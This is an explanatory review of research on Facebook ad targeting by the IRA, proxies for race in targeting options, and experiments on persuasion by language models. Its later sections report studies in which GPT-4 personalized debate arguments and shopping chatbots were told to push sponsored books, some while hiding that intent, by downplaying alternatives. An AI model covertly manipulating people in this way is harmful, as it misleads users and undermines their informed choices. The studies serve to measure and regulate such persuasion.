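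Filipe N. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend that Facebook redesign the suggestion tool and use targeting formulas to decide which ads its staff should check first. These would be ads for very narrow audiences chosen by race, politics or other sensitive topics, and ads with extremely high click-through rates.

This would probably have caught many of the IRA's ads, but it would also catch many legitimate ones, since a civil rights group or a Black history museum would naturally choose the same interests. The researchers had no sample of legitimate ads, so they could not estimate how many a reviewer would have to read for each malicious one. They also did not test whether ads with narrower audiences were more divisive. A high click-through rate can be seen only after people have started to see the ad.

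Facebook mostly responded by removing attributes. In April 2018, it removed thousands of options for excluding people, and that August it removed another 5,000 targeting options. It withdrew the ethnic affinity categories in August 2020. In January 2022, it removed options that referred to causes, organisations or public figures connected with health, race, political affiliation, religion or sexual orientation, and it removed more options in March 2024. As a side effect, researchers can no longer directly repeat the *Media Bias Monitor* method, because they cannot ask Facebook how many people in an audience are liberal or have an African-American affinity.

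Sapiezynski and colleagues found a way around this and used it to test whether the removals had worked. They uploaded voter lists that each contained people of a single party or race, then asked Facebook how many people on each list had a given interest. For two groups A and B, they calculated:

skew = (share of A with the interest − share of B with the interest) ÷ (sum of the two shares)

For example, 12.3% of the Republicans and 5.2% of the Democrats had an interest in the musician Ted Nugent. The skew is therefore 7.1 ÷ 17.5, or about 0.4 toward Republicans.

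Many of the interests that political advertisers used in the month before the 2022 midterm elections still worked as stand-ins for race. "African-American literature" was still available, and political advertisers had spent about $1.5 million on ads that used it. This interest was 4.4 times as common among Black voters as among white voters, a skew of 0.63. Interest in The Shade Room, a celebrity news outlet with a largely Black audience, was almost 16 times as common among Black voters. Advertisers on both sides favoured interests that leaned their way, and some used interests such as Ted Nugent to exclude people from an audience.

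The voter lists came from seven Southern states, so the racial figures may not hold elsewhere. Using such an interest also does not prove bad intent. But the findings suggest that the IRA's basic technique survived the removal of the most obvious labels. Facebook opened a public archive of political ads in May 2018 and added targeting information four years later, which makes the practice easier to study. At the time of the 2022 elections, however, the archive combined each advertiser's targeting choices over a week, so outsiders often could not tell which ad had gone to which audience. The IRA files that Congress released were more informative in this respect.

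In the United States, the Honest Ads Act would have forced platforms to publish targeting information for all the ads in their archives, but Congress never passed it. The European Union went further with a regulation on political advertising, which was new when Sapiezynski and colleagues wrote in 2024. Platforms need a user's explicit consent before they use personal data to target political ads. They may not use data that can reveal a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, either for targeting or for deciding who within an audience sees an ad. The regulation does not ban microtargeting altogether. Its effect on the use of stand-ins for race will depend on whether an interest in a book genre or a celebrity news site counts as data that can reveal race.

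## Horta Ribeiro's experiments on persuasion by language models

The IRA chose who could see each ad, but everyone who saw a given ad read the same text. A large language model (LLM), an AI system such as GPT-4 that learns from text and can hold a conversation, can personalize a message by fitting its content to the recipient. Horta Ribeiro has co-written two papers that test how well LLMs persuade people. In one, GPT-4 debated social and political questions, and in the other, chatbots recommended books. Neither paper cites the 2019 Facebook study.

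### Debating a person or GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant debated an anonymous opponent online, either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to make its arguments more persuasive.

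The researchers drew each topic at random from 30 propositions about American society and politics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 and then learned which side they had been randomly assigned to defend. They had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards they rated their agreement again.

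To measure persuasion, the researchers reversed the ratings of everyone who had argued in favour, subtracting each rating from 6 so that a higher score always meant more agreement with the opponent. For example, if someone defends school uniforms and their rating falls from 4 to 2, their score rises from 2 to 4.

The table compares three kinds of opponent with a human opponent who had no personal facts.

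| Opponent | Change in odds of higher agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with them | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only the last result is statistically significant. The trial therefore gives no firm evidence that GPT-4 without personal facts was more persuasive than a person, or that the facts changed how persuasive human debaters were.

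### What the 81.2% means

The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. An increase of 81.2% multiplies the odds by 1.812. Suppose 30% of people who debate a person end up with a score of 4 or 5. The odds of such a score are then 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying these odds by 1.812 gives 0.78, or a probability of 44%. The probability has risen by 14 percentage points, which is a relative increase of a little under half rather than 81%.

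Salvi and colleagues also express the result as a percentage of comparisons. If one ignores cases in which the two opponents were equally persuasive, the odds that personalized GPT-4 was the more persuasive one are 1.812 to 1:

1.812 ÷ (1.812 + 1) = 1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 64.4%

Two equally good debaters would score 50%. The 64.4% figure leaves out ties and compares debates with different participants, so it is not the share of debates that GPT-4 won.

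Neither number isolates the effect of personalization, since both compare GPT-4 with a human. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with the six facts and GPT-4 without them:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49

Personalization therefore raised the odds by about 49%. The researchers report a P value of 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. They give no confidence interval, but the P value implies one of roughly 2% to 117%, so the gain could be large or close to zero.

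Some later papers miss these distinctions. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, write that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human in roughly two-thirds of trials, but don't mention the ties. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, describe the comparison correctly in their introduction, but in their sample-size calculation they call the result an 81.2% increase in the "probability of persuasion with personalization". This confuses odds with probability and attributes GPT-4's entire lead over human debaters to personalization.

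### How far the debate result goes

In every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants tended to move away from their opponent's position and towards the side they had been told to defend. Personalized GPT-4's advantage therefore comes partly from avoiding this shift. In a simpler analysis, the researchers estimate that it moved people 0.36 points further on the five-point scale than a human opponent did.

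Salvi and colleagues do not know why the six facts helped. GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with and without them, using more analytical language than people did. They suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues when it had the facts, which is plausible but untested.

Participants recognized GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time. Those who thought they were facing an AI agreed with their opponent more, perhaps because conceding to a machine is less embarrassing, or perhaps because good arguments made them suspect their opponent was an AI. When the researchers adjusted for these beliefs, the effect of personalized GPT-4 fell only slightly, to 70.2%.

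The authors give four main limitations:

- Participants argued for a random side, so human opponents may have been defending views they did not hold. When the researchers kept only opponents who agreed with their assigned side, the effect was still significant, but its confidence interval ran from 6.2% to 367.3%.
- The debates had a fixed structure and anonymous participants, unlike most arguments online.
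- The time limits may have hurt human debaters, especially those who also had to read and use personal information.
- Prolific's members differ from the general population, and they knew they were in an experiment.

The authors cite Redmiles's comparison of survey samples among the evidence that results from Prolific often generalize, but that study did not include Prolific. They describe their trial as a proof of concept. The human debaters were ordinary members of the public, so the trial did not test GPT-4 against professional campaigners. In Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), the computer scientist David Losada questioned whether a real persuader could easily learn someone's ethnicity or political affiliation.

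The finding that unpersonalized GPT-4 was roughly as persuasive as a person is also a poor guide to what current models can do, because it is old by the standards of AI. The debates took place between December 2023 and April 2024, and the preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), identifies the model as gpt-4-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-4. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the models outperformed standard campaign ads. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

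### Does personalization make LLMs more persuasive?

The largest body of evidence suggests that personalization helps only a little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran three experiments with a combined sample of 76,977, in which British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 LLMs. They measured opinions on a 100-point scale and compared people who had talked to a persuading model with people who had not. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no more than 1 point with any of the three methods they used.

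Other changes mattered more. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence increased its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The researchers also used post-training, which adjusts a model after its initial training on text. In their most successful version, a second model selected the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 options. This added 2.3 points for the open-source models they tested, but less for models that AI companies had already refined. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

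Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used GPT-4 in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school education with 1,819. Some participants read a generic argument against their position, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their traits and beliefs. Most of the AI treatments shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and tailoring made no clear difference. The smallest difference the experiments could detect was about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would have missed a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. Argyle and colleagues caution that other kinds of personal information might work better.

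The three designs differ in ways that could affect the value of personalization:

| | Debate trial | Hackenburg and colleagues | Argyle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Timed debate | Open conversation of 2 to 10 turns | Single message, for the tailoring test |
| Participant's role | Defends a random side | Gives own views | Reads the message |
| Information used | Six personal facts | Initial opinion and reasons for it, plus personal facts in some versions | Traits and beliefs from a survey |

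In an open conversation, people reveal what they think, so even a model with no prior information can adapt to them. In the debate trial, participants often defended views they did not hold, and GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences per stage, so prior information about them might have been more useful there. This could explain some of the difference, but nobody has tested it directly.

Chance is another likely explanation. Personalized GPT-4's 0.36-point lead over human debaters is 9% of the distance from 1 to 5. About two-thirds of that lead comes from personalization, if the lead is divided in proportion to the logarithms of the odds ratios (ln 1.49 ÷ ln 1.81). Personalization's share is equivalent to about 6 points on a 100-point scale, with a plausible range from just above zero to about 12. An average gain of 0.43 points is near the bottom of this range, so the two results do not flatly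 contradict each other. The larger experiments are far more precise, and small trials that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects, so the typical gain from personalization is probably much closer to half a point than to 6.

Dalmiere and colleagues had 835 people read texts on the ten topics where opinions had shifted most in the debate trial. GPT-4's personalized texts changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. All the AI-written texts were personalized, so the study did not test personalization itself, but it suggests that GPT-4's success in debates does not carry over to texts that people simply read. Their paper also cites four studies by Matz and others, with 1,788 participants, in which personalized messages from ChatGPT had more influence than generic ones.

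Meguellati and colleagues tested ads for an invented phone. They cite the GPT-4 debates and a "Ribeiro et al." on the political abuse of Facebook's ad targeting, a description that fits the Facebook study. In their first experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote one-line ads for people high in openness or neuroticism, two standard personality traits. People high in openness rated the ad for their trait 4.14 out of 5, while other people rated it 3.71, but open people may rate any ad more generously. Matching ads to neuroticism showed no benefit.

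In their second experiment, 800 people chose between human-made and AI-made ads that were not personalized, and 59.1% preferred the AI-made ads. The AI ads in this experiment came from newer models and included images, so the result doesn't show that generic ads work better than personalized ones. It does show that people can prefer an AI-made ad to a human-made one even when the AI has no information about them.

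### Chatbots that sell books

Political opinions are hard to measure, and people can change their survey answers without consequence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a choice with a small material consequence. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495, on the understanding that they would receive it. The researchers secretly and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

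Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

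| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format alone made little difference, and the 4.4-point gap between search and neutral chat was not significant. Instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference. The researchers found no significant differences between the five models. When the chatbot hid its intent, it was less effective but still persuaded many people, and few of them noticed.

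The researchers correctly conclude that labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, but this does not mean labels had no effect. Their reported standard errors imply that labels and a warning could have lowered the rate by as much as 12 points or raised it by about 1. They also ran the labelled condition in February 2026, a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison was not strictly randomized.

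The low detection score in the labelled condition is also open to interpretation. Someone who saw a "Sponsored" label might not call the chatbot biased, because it had disclosed the sponsorship. The researchers similarly suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them with how the chatbot was arguing.

### Did people value the books they chose?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the five conditions. The researchers infer that the chatbots created genuine interest, since people who had given in to pressure should have been more likely to take the money.

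This is only modest evidence. Every book in the catalogue cost at least $2.99, yet most people preferred $1 to their book, so many of them cannot have wanted it very much, however they found it. The test also cannot show whether the chatbot steered people away from a book they would have liked more.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 in neutral chat and by an insignificant 1.2 with search. For the openly persuasive chatbot without labels, the drop means roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds.

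### Playing down the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the chatbots persuaded people. They identified eleven tactics and, after checking the method against human judgements, used three other LLMs to find them in the conversations. The chatbots enthusiastically praised almost every sponsored book. They linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes much more often than they did other books, which they gave caveats or flat, minimal descriptions. They rarely made outright false claims.

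The tactics most strongly associated with a sponsored choice were caveats about the alternatives and dull descriptions of them, followed by personalization. It is harder for a reader to notice that a chatbot has said too little about one book than to check an exaggerated claim about another.

These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics. A reader who already liked the sponsored book might have led the chatbot to say less about the others. The researchers could also learn little about the effect of praise, because almost every conversation included it.

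The researchers acknowledge that they studied one cheap product in a single session. Participants did not spend their own money, and the researchers asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. A chatbot might have less influence on real shoppers, who can compare prices and reviews. But its influence might grow if a real seller used it to promote books that suited the reader instead of random ones.

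### What Horta Ribeiro and co-authors recommend

In the debate paper, Salvi and colleagues urge online platforms to take AI persuasion seriously and develop countermeasures, such as using LLMs to write personalized replies to disinformation. They expect more detailed data, such as personality traits, to make personalized persuasion stronger. The small gains in later, larger experiments make this less certain.

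In the shopping paper, Salvi and colleagues make more specific proposals. They consider "Sponsored" labels necessary but far from sufficient, because the persuasion occurs throughout the conversation and a label marks only the product. They suggest that regulators could require companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals, allow independent audits of chatbots' instructions, or restrict the persuasive techniques that shopping chatbots may use. They also warn that people could use the same covert persuasion for political microtargeting, health misinformation or financial manipulation.

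Horta Ribeiro received an eBay research grant in November 2025 to develop ethical practices for shopping with AI agents. The paper discloses the grant and states that eBay neither funded nor influenced the experiments. The proposals would restrict how companies like eBay could use shopping chatbots, so they do not obviously serve eBay's interests. But the experiments tested only labels and warnings, and audits or a separation of recommendations from advertising could be hard to enforce.
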